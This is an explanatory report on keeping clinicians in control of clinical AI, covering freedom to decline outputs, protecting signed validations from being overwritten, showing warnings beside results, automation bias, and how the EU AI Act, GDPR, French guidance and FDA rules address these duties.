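# Keeping clinicians in charge of clinical AI: declining recommendations, protecting human validations and showing warnings with results

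## How an AI output becomes a clinical decision

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from past data rather than hand-written rules) to produce an output for a patient's care, such as a finding on a scan, a score, a proposed treatment or a draft note. A clinician then makes the final decision, at least formally. Under guidance for professionals from Spain's health ministry, AI may help to detect disease on an X-ray, warn of a drug interaction or prepare a report, while diagnosis and treatment remain the professional's responsibility, according to La Opinión Coruña's *Sanidad fija límites al uso de la IA en las consultas* (2026).

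How much control a doctor's final say gives her depends on ordinary features of the software, such as whether she can decline an AI output without losing ten minutes and whether the version she signed is still the one on screen a week later. A warning about the system's limits doesn't help her if it is only in a manual she has never opened.

Such software is already common. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the French hospital federation in which 65% of the 110 participating public hospitals had AI in live use. Hospitals already using AI may have been more likely to take part, and the figure does not separate clinical tools from administrative ones. The paper is a working draft of guidance for HAS, France's national health authority, and the CNIL, its data protection regulator.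 The two bodies adopted a final version in November 2026. Staff also bring in their own tools. Clubic's *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux* mentions a separate survey in which 32% of hospital workers said they used personal AI tools.

### What appears on the screen

Some clinical AI tools mark findings on an image, such as a box around a suspected fracture or an arrow pointing to a lung nodule. In radiotherapy, contouring software outlines a tumour and the nearby organs so that the team can aim the beam. Clinicians can look at the same image and disagree with a finding or correct an outline.

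A risk model condenses many measurements into one number, such as a 62% chance that a patient will deteriorate within hours, and the system sends an alert once that number passes a threshold. The clinician has to reconstruct the reasons from the chart, which makes the score harder to challenge. Treatment suggestions go further and propose an action, such as a drug, a dose or a referral. An output that proposes an action or a conclusion is a recommendation.

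A reordered worklist is an AI output, though it is easy to overlook as one. For example, some software reads incoming head scans and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's queue. This pushes other patients' scans down, but the radiologist simply opens the next scan and sees no written recommendation that she could reject. Guidance from Renner and colleagues covers tools that organise patient flow in emergency departments and operating theatres, as well as fracture detectors and drafting assistants.

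Generative models, which compose new text, also draft notes by transcribing a consultation and turning it into a report, or by summarising a long file. The clinician then proofreads the note instead of writing it. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, points out that a tool for drafting reports raises different issues from one for analysing images, and that introducing a tool can change who does which task and at what step anyone checks the result.

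Some models show the user no separate output. Renner and colleagues observe that manufacturers can build AI inconspicuously into a medical device, for example to improve the resolution of an image. The doctor sees a scan and can't decline an AI contribution that she doesn't know is there.

### From X-ray to plaster cast

An emergency doctor sees a man who fell on his outstretched hand. The radiographer takes two views of the wrist, and the imaging system sends both to a fracture detector. These images are the input data and may be all the model receives. The doctor has pressed on the bones and knows where it hurts. The doctor's judgement and the model's output therefore rest on different evidence, which is a reason to want both. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, by Wilson, Natali and colleagues, lists informational overlap as one of eight dimensions that describe how human and machine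 contributions combine in a clinical decision.

The model scores each region of the image on how strongly it resembles the fractures in the training data. A threshold that somebody chose beforehand determines which scores count as findings. If the threshold is 0.50, the display draws a box around a region that scores 0.51 but leaves one that scores 0.49 unmarked, just like healthy bone. The doctor therefore sees only the part of the model's result that a designer decided to show her.

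The doctor now makes her judgment, and the order of the steps matters. Wilson and colleagues refer to two protocols from earlier work by Federico Cabitza and others: "Hound", in which the human forms a view before seeing the AI's advice, and "Ram", in which the advice comes first. Under Hound the doctor has her own opinion to compare with the box, whereas under Ram she starts from the box and may read the image looking for reasons to agree with it.

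She writes her conclusion and signs it. Signing is the usual form of human validation, in which an authorised clinician confirms or corrects content and makes it the version of record. The report then enters the patient record, where the fracture clinic and the man's GP will read it and other software may use it. Clinicians then act on the report by putting on a cast, ordering a second scan, or bandaging the injury and sending the man home.

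Departments don't always follow this order. The patient may get the cast before anyone signs the report. With the worklist, the action comes before any human judgement, because the AI has already reordered the queue when the radiologist starts reading.

### A nurse with an alert, a GP with a draft

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can kill. On a hospital ward, a model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis as new pulse, temperature and laboratory readings arrive. A nurse gets an alert about the man in bed 12. She can examine him, call a doctor or dismiss the alert. In many hospitals she cannot prescribe the antibiotics herself, so she has to decide whether to interrupt her work and call a doctor, whom she may have to wake.

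How a nurse responds to a sepsis alert will depend on the alerts she has seen before, and when a condition is uncommon, most of those can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that the system catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. It produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one alert in seven is real, and it misses four patients with sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right about six times out of seven, and after enough weeks of such alerts she may well stop looking at them closely. This loss of attention from seeing many alerts of little value is called alert fatigue.

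A GP talks with a patient about her blood pressure while software records the conversation and drafts the consultation note. The draft is fluent and nearly right, but it lists a penicillin allergy that neither of them mentioned. Generative models sometimes produce statements like this, called hallucinations, which have no basis in the source material but read as smoothly as the rest.

Someone who was not in the room is unlikely to catch an invented allergy in the note, so Renner and colleagues advise against letting an absent third party, such as a medical secretary, validate it. Under the final French guidance, as Clubic reports, the practice should delete the audio as soon as someone has validated the transcript. This protects the patient's privacy but makes the note even harder to check after the GP signs it. If a question comes up a month later, only the signed note and the GP's and patient's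 memories remain.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect on a patient until a person has reviewed it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without review. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), places these arrangements on a scale from more human oversight to less.

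The fracture detector, the sepsis alert and the drafted note all have a human in the loop by design, because a person has to order the cast, start the antibiotic or sign the note. A worklist that sorts itself has a human on the loop, because the radiologist can open a scan from further down the list, but only if she thinks to. The human would be out of the loop in a screening programme where software clears scans as normal and no clinician opens them. Renner and colleagues conclude that such a programme appears contrary to current rules, though they also call for a public debate on whether society wants to allow it.

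The labels fit whole products rather badly, though. Nobody received an alert about the four patients with sepsis whose scores stayed under the threshold, so nobody reviewed the model's results for them. The product has a human in the loop only when it sends an alert. Ordinary nursing rounds may still catch those patients, provided that the hospital has not reduced the rounds because of the software.

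Saying that a person has reviewed an AI output leaves much unspecified. Renner and colleagues leave open whether the reviewer should be directly involved in the patient's care, what qualification they need, when they should review the output, and whether they should see every case or a selection. They find no standard way of organising such review. They advise matching it to the stakes, with a human checking every result where the decision weighs heavily on care, such as when it leads to an invasive procedure. AMIA cautions that a human check is not enough by itself and that the timing of the clinician's involvement matters.

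### Automation bias

A qualified reviewer who checks an AI output on time can still add nothing if she defers to the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, when the evidence or one's own judgement would support a different conclusion.

Following a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. For example, the detector draws a box around a faint line on the wrist X-ray, but the line is the channel of a small blood vessel. The doctor found no tenderness at that spot, which ought to make her doubt a fresh break, yet she follows the detector and puts the arm in a cast.

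An error of omission occurs when a clinician misses a problem, or fails to act on it, because the system did not flag it. The detector marks nothing, so the doctor looks at the image more briefly than she otherwise would and sends home a patient whose fracture she could have seen. The nurse can make the same mistake if her patient is newly confused and breathing fast, but she waits until the next round because no alert has come. Renner and colleagues recommend regular audits of the cases that a system failed to detect, to guard against omissions that come from overconfidence in the tool.

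A doctor shows automation bias only when she had better evidence available and relied on the AI output instead. If she follows wrong advice that she had no means of recognising as wrong, she has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Relying on a system that is usually right is not in itself bias either. Experiments can measure how often automation bias occurs and whether a different interface helps.

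### Where control fails

Automation bias is a failure in the clinician's judgement. Clinicians can also lose control of a decision because of how the software, or the organisation around it, works. This happens at three points between the AI's output and the clinical action.

Clinicians may be allowed to refuse an AI output but find it impractical to do so. Accepting the sepsis alert might take one tap, while dismissing it takes a typed justification and a call to the supervisor. The GP's practice might have shortened its appointments because the drafting software saves time, so that a doctor who would rather write his own notes runs late all day. Some systems are already indispensable for certain procedures, as Renner and colleagues note, so clinicians have almost no option of working without them. At this point, the duty is to ensure that users are free to decline, which means they can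 ignore, reject or replace an output, or choose not to use the system for a given patient.

Software can also displace a clinician's decision after she has signed it. Suppose the emergency doctor signs a report of "no fracture". That night the provider installs a new version of the detector, the software reads the stored images again, and by morning the record opens with "fracture suspected", with her report one click further down. The new finding may be correct, but no one has decided to accept it, and her colleague in the fracture clinic can't tell which of the two statements a doctor stands behind. He could tell if the software showed the finding beside her report as a new output awaiting review. Software must not overwrite a human validation without a new decision by an authorised person. This rule covers both replacing the validated content and changing which version appears as current.

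Lastly, a clinician may never see a warning that applies to her patient. Suppose the detector's instructions for use exclude children, whose bones have growth plates near the ends that a model trained on adults can misclassify as fractures. The hospital has a copy of the instructions, as Renner and colleagues recommend for every organisation using such a system. A doctor opens the X-ray of a nine-year-old and sees a box labelled "fracture, 91%". Nothing on the screen mentions the exclusion, and she has no particular reason to look for it in the manual. The duty is to show a system's limits and warnings alongside the result.

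## What laws and health authorities require

In the European Union, the AI Act deals most directly with a clinician's control over software. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI used to diagnose or treat patients, and Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. EU data protection law also restricts automated decisions about people, and France has additional rules. In the United States, how strictly software is regulated depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis for its advice.

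### Article 14, point by point

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition consolidated at 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Using a fracture detector designed for adults on a nine-year-old is an example of foreseeable misuse.

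Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions. For instance, a nurse would need to know that the sepsis model misses one case in five, and to notice if alerts stop because the laboratory feed has failed. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. If the screen shows 62%, the nurse has to know whether that is the patient's chance of deteriorating or his rank among the patients on the ward.

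Point (b) names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as nearly all clinical AI does. Read literally, this is a modest requirement that a provider could meet with a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course. Point (b) does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, or to change the interface if they do so often.

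Point (d) is the closest the act comes to a right to decline. Overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The emergency doctor can choose not to open the fracture detector for one patient, or look at the box it draws and still rely on her own reading. Because she can decide this "in any particular situation", she doesn't have to show first that the detector is generally faulty. Reversing goes further, because it means undoing an output that has already had an effect, such as a scan's new place in the queue.

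The text doesn't make this power depend on giving a reason or mention how long using it may take, but it doesn't stop a provider from asking for a reason either. A nurse who must fill in a long form to dismiss an alert can still override it in the literal sense. Paragraph 1 gives a better basis for objecting to such a form, since oversight that takes too much effort is hard to call effective.

Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. On a ward, the state would be safe only if staff knew the alerts were off. Renner and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to plan for rapid deactivation after a serious incident and to rehearse working without the system.

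The abilities in paragraph 4 of Article 14 are required only for the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and a hospital might assign oversight to the head of radiology rather than to the emergency doctor on a night shift. The European Commission text also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

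Article 14 doesn't require a human to review every clinical output before it takes effect. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, paragraph 5 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. The article has no equivalent clause for medicine. An automatically sorted radiology worklist could therefore comply if the supervising radiologist can notice a bad ordering and change it.

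### The provider builds the control and the hospital staffs it

Article 14(3) describes two ways to secure oversight, and a provider may use one or both. It can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must decide what the measures are in both cases, so it can't sell a detector with no way to reject a finding and leave the hospital to work out what oversight should involve.

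Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must use it according to its instructions and monitor it in use. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Renner and colleagues explain that the hospital must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay if following the instructions could create a risk, and must report a serious incident immediately.

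Suppose the nurse on the ward can't dismiss a sepsis alert without calling a supervisor. If the software requires the call, the provider is responsible for that design fault under Article 14. If the software lets her dismiss the alert but a hospital policy requires the call, she may lack the authority that Article 26 demands. A shift with too few nurses to examine flagged patients is a harder case, because the "necessary support" in Article 26 can plausibly include enough time to check them, but the article sets no minimum.

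Renner and colleagues point out that a self-employed doctor is often both the deployer who chose the system and its user. Such a doctor has to arrange their own training and time to oversee it. According to Clubic, the final French guidance lets the doctor get help from the supplier with the training that high-risk tools require, and write this into the contract. A hospital that builds its own AI medical device is also its provider, and takes on at least some of the design duties.

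### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law amending the act, postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

Most clinical AI falls under the August 2028 date. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale, as they do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The fracture detector and the sepsis model would both normally count as high-risk. Annex III separately covers a few health uses, including emergency patient triage, so a hospital may have to prepare for the earlier date with one product and the later date with another.

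The act's transitional rule also exempts high-risk systems sold before these duties start to apply to them, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could buy a detector in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying to the product. The medical device regulations already apply to it, and it needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements.

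Software that drafts consultation notes may fall outside Article 14, because if it only writes up what the doctor and patient said, it will often be neither a medical device nor an Annex III use. It can still do harm, for example by inventing a penicillin allergy. Renner and colleagues' recommendations apply to all AI used in care, including this software, whatever its risk class. When software outside the device rules is used for decisions that strongly affect a patient, they advise hospitals to validate and monitor it as strictly as a medical device.

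### Why a signature may not make a decision human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to all of these products when they process patient data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Renner and colleagues give the clinical examples of deciding who receives care first, which pathway a patient follows and which treatment begins.

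A judgment of the EU Court of Justice (C-634/21, 7 December 2023) weakens the argument that a decision is not "solely" automated when a hospital lets software decide and has somebody click "approve" each time. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

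The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to turn to, because the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment is about credit, and the Court did not set out what a doctor must do before signing. Renner and colleagues infer from it that human intervention has to go beyond simple validation. This is reasonable, because if the number determines the outcome in practice, the person who passes it on has not made the decision, even if they signed it. They say real oversight comes from a professional who can understand, check, correct or contradict the AI's result, and who has the training and all the information and means needed to do so.

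Two doctors can receive the same sepsis score for the same patient and prescribe the same antibiotics after different amounts of review. One examines the patient and reads his chart before prescribing. The other approves the antibiotics from her phone without opening the chart, as she does for every patient above the threshold, so she adds little beyond a signature.

It is difficult to tell from hospital data whether a doctor is using her own judgment or just following the software. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that she is just following it, because a careful doctor will usually agree with a model that is usually right. An inspector would learn more from whether she had the chart open, how long she spent on it and whether anyone on the ward ever departs from the score. The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much.

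When a decision uses health data, the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR apply only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Renner and colleagues find that French healthcare can currently rely on neither, because no French or EU text expressly authorises automated decisions in care and they consider consent generally unsuitable. They conclude that French law currently forbids, in principle, fully automated decisions about a patient's care, including screening.

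This reading also creates a problem for worklists. If deciding who receives care first can be an automated decision, software that moves a patient down the queue may make one before a radiologist has looked at the case. A ten-minute delay probably doesn't affect the patient significantly, but a day's delay might. A radiologist who can correct the order would satisfy Article 14, but the GDPR may require someone to have considered that patient's place in it.

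Patients can also ask for an explanation. Renner and colleagues note that in a later case, C-203/22 of February 2025, the Court required information about an automated decision to be relevant, transparent, comprehensible and accessible. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions made with certain high-risk systems. A doctor who approved a score without reading the information behind it would have trouble explaining the decision.

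### France: informing the patient and protecting the doctor's freedom

Article L. 4001-3 of the French public health code, from 2021, applies to professionals who use a medical device with AI trained on large amounts of data for prevention, diagnosis or care. They must make sure that the patient knows about the AI and is told of the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved are also entitled to know that AI has been used and to have access to the patient data and results. This entitlement affects clinicians' control more directly, since a doctor can hardly set aside a contribution from AI without knowing about it.

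The article leaves the details to implementing rules, which are still being prepared, according to Clubic. The health authority (HAS, 2026) already tells patients that professionals must disclose their use of AI medical devices and that only a medical professional can make a diagnosis.

Older provisions in the same code support the doctor's freedom to disagree. Renner and colleagues cite one that forbids doctors to give up their professional independence in any form, and another under which patients make decisions about their health together with the professional. Neither mentions AI, but together they make it hard to justify a hospital policy that requires doctors to follow a model.

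HAS and the CNIL, the data protection regulator, set out what this means for hospitals and practices in a draft guide dated 16 February 2026. The draft was open to consultation from 5 March to 16 April, according to AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. The two bodies adopted the guide on 18 November, and the CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins* now presents the published version. Entrevue's *Consultation médicale et intelligence artificielle* gives 27 November as the publication date.

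The final guide has eleven sheets, and each starts with the legal obligations before one to three priority principles, Clubic reports. It creates no new obligations, as Aude Frapin reports for the French medical news site Egora. The recommendations numbered 8.1 to 8.4 are those of the February draft:

- **8.1** calls for human oversight of every individual decision made with AI, and for a record of that oversight. A trained professional remains essential however good the scientific evidence for the system.
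- **8.2** matches oversight to the stakes, with full review for high-impact decisions and lighter checks on selected cases for non-clinical uses.
- **8.3** asks hospitals to write the checks into internal protocols, including the alert thresholds and who is responsible for what. One example is a rule that no diagnosis, and no decision to withhold treatment, may rest on the AI alone.
- **8.4** asks for an explicit guarantee of the practitioner's freedom of decision when faced with an AI proposal. Hospitals should remind staff that final responsibility stays with a human, encourage them to use their own clinical judgement, and set up a procedure for disagreements where one is needed.

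Recommendation 8.2 is unclear about tools that fall between the lighter checks and full review. A tool that suggests when to repeat a routine blood test is clinical, so the lighter checks don't fit, but its effect on the patient may be too small to require full review. Such cases would have to be settled locally, using the draft's general principle of proportionality.

Recommendation 8.4 is more useful to a doctor than Article 14(4)(d) in one respect, because it concerns the practitioner rather than whoever the hospital has assigned to oversight. The final version still focuses on the practitioner, since every decision made with the tool goes through the professional in charge of the patient. Clubic reports that this professional must validate each decision.

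The guide by Renner and colleagues has a narrower reach than Article 14 because it addresses hospitals and professionals and expressly excludes software suppliers. A hospital can promise its doctors that they may reject a finding, but if the software has no button for doing so, the hospital has to negotiate with the supplier.

The draft distinguishes legal obligations from "standard" recommendations, which most organisations should apply. These recommendations are not law, but they may serve as a reference in an audit, a certification or a lawsuit. HAS also certifies French hospitals, and its current certification cycle already includes two criteria on AI.

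Renner and colleagues advise giving a patient full information beforehand if care rests mainly on an AI prediction and there are no other clinical data that a human could assess objectively. Human review is difficult in such cases because the doctor, though free to reject the prediction, has little evidence to judge it by. Her review may amount to deciding whether the system is reliable enough to use for this kind of patient at all.

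### The American test: can the clinician check the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software is not regulated as a device. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. It is final guidance but is not binding by itself. The binding rule is in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which, as the FDA explains, removed some software from the legal definition of a device.

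Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as the waveform of a heart tracing. It must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

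Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. American developers therefore have a commercial reason to make recommendations checkable, whereas Article 14 requires oversight of systems that are already regulated.

The FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion, the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and list the required data. A plain-language description should explain how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the input. Developers may use another approach that achieves the same end, and some may need to test with users whether it does.

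The statutory test depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a product can still pass even if a doctor never opens the guideline, inputs and study results that are one click away. However, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because both affect whether a real review is likely.

Urgency alone can bring software under device oversight. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can avoid device oversight, but the same tool can't if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The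 FDA makes a similar distinction between choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain and choosing one for acute back pain after an injury.

The fracture detector is a device in any case, because it analyses an image. A sepsis model might meet the first criterion if it used only routine vital signs and single laboratory results, which the FDA generally does not treat as a pattern. It would still fail the fourth criterion, because the nurse has to act quickly.

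This is a sensible way to deal with time pressure. When the clinician can't check the advice, the regulator can examine the product instead, and a glance at the screen doesn't have to count as a review. However, device status does little for the nurse's freedom to decline. It brings the sepsis model under FDA oversight, but the fourth criterion doesn't entitle her to dismiss the model's alerts.

In its January guidance, the FDA also loosens the rule on single recommendations. Software that gives one specific output or directive fails the third criterion, whereas a list of options can pass. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software could therefore recommend a particular antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, without going through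 device regulation. A doctor who sees only one drug has no alternative on the screen to compare, so it matters more that she can review the basis for the recommendation.

### How the texts compare on the three duties

| Text | Freedom to decline | Protection of a human validation | Warnings with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse an output | No express rule | Overseers must be able to understand limits, but the article does not fix where warnings appear |
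| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions need meaningful human involvement, with narrow exceptions | No express rule | No rule on clinical displays |
| Article L. 4001-3 | No express rule | No express rule | Patients and professionals must know that AI was used |
| HAS and CNIL draft, 8.1 to 8.4 | Hospitals should guarantee the practitioner's freedom explicitly | No express rule | Reviewers need all the information required for the task |
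| FDA, fourth criterion | Clinicians must be able to review the basis, with no separate right to decline | No express rule | The output should flag missing or unexpected data, while other limits may go in the labelling |

None of these provisions expressly forbids software from overwriting what a clinician has validated. That prohibition has to be inferred, and some texts support the inference more strongly than others.

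One argument based on Article 14(4)(d) is that if the emergency doctor rejects a suspected fracture and a software update restores it overnight, her power to override lasted only until the update. A provider could reply that the restored finding is a new output, which she is free to override again. That reply is weak if the system doesn't notify her that the finding has returned.

The GDPR helps where the replacement changes the patient's care. If the new finding automatically cancels his discharge plan and books him for a cast, the software has made a decision that no human has considered. The GDPR also requires hospitals to protect the integrity of personal data, which is hard to reconcile with letting software silently alter a signed report. But if the software only moves the report one click further down and leaves its text intact, the data are arguably undamaged, even though the next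 reader sees the wrong version first.

The French draft comes closest in practical terms. Renner and colleagues want the professional in charge of the patient to review AI results that enter the medical record, and they recommend keeping those results in a dedicated section, marked with their source. A hospital that did both would keep its "no fracture" report separate from the detector's new finding, which the professional would still have to review. The draft doesn't prohibit the software from changing which of the two appears first.

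The program that does the overwriting may not be an AI system. Article 14 would not apply to an ordinary record system, for example, even if it were set to show the newest entry at the top. A hospital that wants a firm rule against overwriting can write one into its contracts with both suppliers, along with a requirement for advance notice of AI updates, which Renner and colleagues advise hospitals to demand.

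## What makes a clinician free to decline a recommendation

A clinician's freedom to decline an AI output depends on four conditions. The screen must include an option to decline, and declining must take about as much effort as accepting. The clinician must also have the time and information to judge the output, and be able to decline it without penalty.

### The conditions in practice

When a doctor rejects a finding from the fracture detector, the rejection has to change what the next reader sees. She may be able to type "no fracture" into her report, but if the detector's box stays on the stored image with no sign that she rejected it, staff at the fracture clinic will see a finding that looks unanswered.

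The effort of declining matters most when outputs are frequent. In the earlier illustration, 98 of 114 sepsis alerts were false. Suppose a nurse can accept an alert in five seconds, by tapping once to page a doctor, but needs 40 seconds to dismiss one because they have to type a reason. Dismissing the false alerts would take about 65 minutes. Accepting them would take about eight, but would send doctors on 98 unnecessary trips. Choosing a reason from a short list would take much less effort than typing one, especially if accepting an alert took a similar click.

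The GP can change any word of her drafted note, but she may not have time. To find the invented penicillin allergy, she has to read the whole draft while she still remembers the conversation, and her next patient is waiting. Checking advice can also lengthen the visit. The news site iAfrica reported that clinicians in Kenya who used AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes for errors, spent a median of 16.4 minutes with each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. If a clinic introduced such a tool without changing its timetable, clinicians would have less time to disagree with the tool's advice.

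The sepsis nurse may have enough time but too little information. If the screen shows only "62%", she can't tell whether the score is based on a pulse she has just taken or on yesterday's laboratory result.

Penalties for declining a recommendation are often informal, such as a monthly list of the doctors who override the most recommendations. A hospital can reasonably ask a doctor to explain a refusal that went badly, but it penalises refusal if colleagues who followed bad advice never have to explain themselves.

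### Five ways to decline

Clinicians can decline an output in several ways, and the software has to support each of them differently.

| What the doctor does | With the wrist X-ray | What the software must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use the system | Reads the images without the detector | Opening the images without running the analysis |
| Ignores the output | Sees the box and reports her own reading | Finishing the report without answering the finding |
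| Rejects it | Marks the box as wrong | Showing later readers that she rejected it |
| Replaces it | Deletes the box and marks a different break | Entering a finding that the AI did not propose |
| Defers | Leaves the question open until a second scan | Keeping the finding pending and reminding someone |

An October 2026 study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, shows why rejecting a recommendation and replacing it need separate options. Clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times, keeping their first diagnosis in 90 cases and choosing a third one in 14. If the screen had offered only their first diagnosis and the AI's, they could not have recorded those 14 answers.

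### Pre-filled orders and unequal buttons

A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. Samal, Chen and colleagues studied an alert with defaults, used for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure (*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, 2025). The alert used fixed rules rather than a learned model. It opened with two orders already ticked, for a drug and a blood test. Clicking "accept" sent them to a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. A doctor who disagreed had to untick the orders and then either give a reason or choose "remind me next visit".

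The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and postponed it in 14.6%. They did not have to give a reason for postponing, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that some may have postponed to avoid giving one. When one way of declining is easier than another, the logged responses may reflect the interface more than what the doctors thought.

Doctors often accepted an order without going on to sign it. They signed 33% of the accepted orders to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, and 12% of those to change its dose. The separate signature gave them a second chance to decline, but in four cases a doctor appears to have signed for a drug in error. One patient found a drug on their medication list that they had never taken. If the box had started out empty, the doctor would have had to select the drug before signing for it.

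A doctor who declines a pre-filled order may still follow the advice. Patients whose doctors saw the alert received care in line with its advice more often than patients in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), partly because doctors wrote their own orders outside the alert. The alert's timing was a problem because it appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before the doctor had seen the patient. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

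Defaults can also set the amount prescribed. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, some health organisations pre-filled them with three, five or seven days' supply, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. A prescriber can change the number, but she first has to notice that her organisation chose it.

Accept and reject buttons should be equally prominent and take the same number of clicks, and pressing Enter should not accept by default. We have little direct evidence on how much this matters. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that an extra confirmation step raised simulated psychologists' acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23%. However, the simulation had a "friction" setting that turned an unlikely override into an acceptance, so the increase may reflect the program's rules rather than how psychologists behave.

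### Interrupting the clinician or waiting to be asked

Software can show the same advice in a window that interrupts the clinician's work or in a less intrusive place. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues built two versions of a recommendation to prescribe an ACE inhibitor for heart failure (*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 2019). One interrupted the clinician during ordering, and the other appeared in a sidebar.

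Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared two ways of alerting clinicians to a patient's suicide risk. At neurology clinics in Tennessee, a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or higher, the software randomly selected either a pop-up window or an icon in the patient summary for that visit. Hovering over the icon opened the same window. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the icon (4%).

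Clinicians could easily ignore the icon, but this made it a poor test of their judgement, because the log doesn't record whether they considered it and decided against an assessment or never noticed it. Clinicians who saw the pop-up still declined to assess the patient in more than half of the visits, so the interruption did not take away their choice.

A click on "accept" doesn't prove that the clinician acted on the recommendation. Walsh and colleagues found a documented assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits in which clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the patient. Some clinicians may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked just to close the window. The trial can't show whether those who declined were right, because no suicide attempts were recorded in either group during the 30-day follow-up.

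Another option is to show the output only when the clinician asks for it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes drug-safety checks that a doctor sees only after pressing a button. A similar button on a fracture detector would let the doctor read the X-ray first and then choose, for each patient, whether to consult the AI. However, a doctor who is confident in a wrong reading has little reason to press it.

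AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, changes its display according to how serious the problem is. OpenAI, whose model it uses, describes a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that clinicians may choose to open, and a red pop-up that they must view before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a case in which a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic prescription. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a later randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 visits to 16 clinics.

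Clinicians have to look at the red pop-up, but they still make the decision. In the 2025 study, they initially ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, according to iAfrica. Two patients' deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts, and in one of these cases the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

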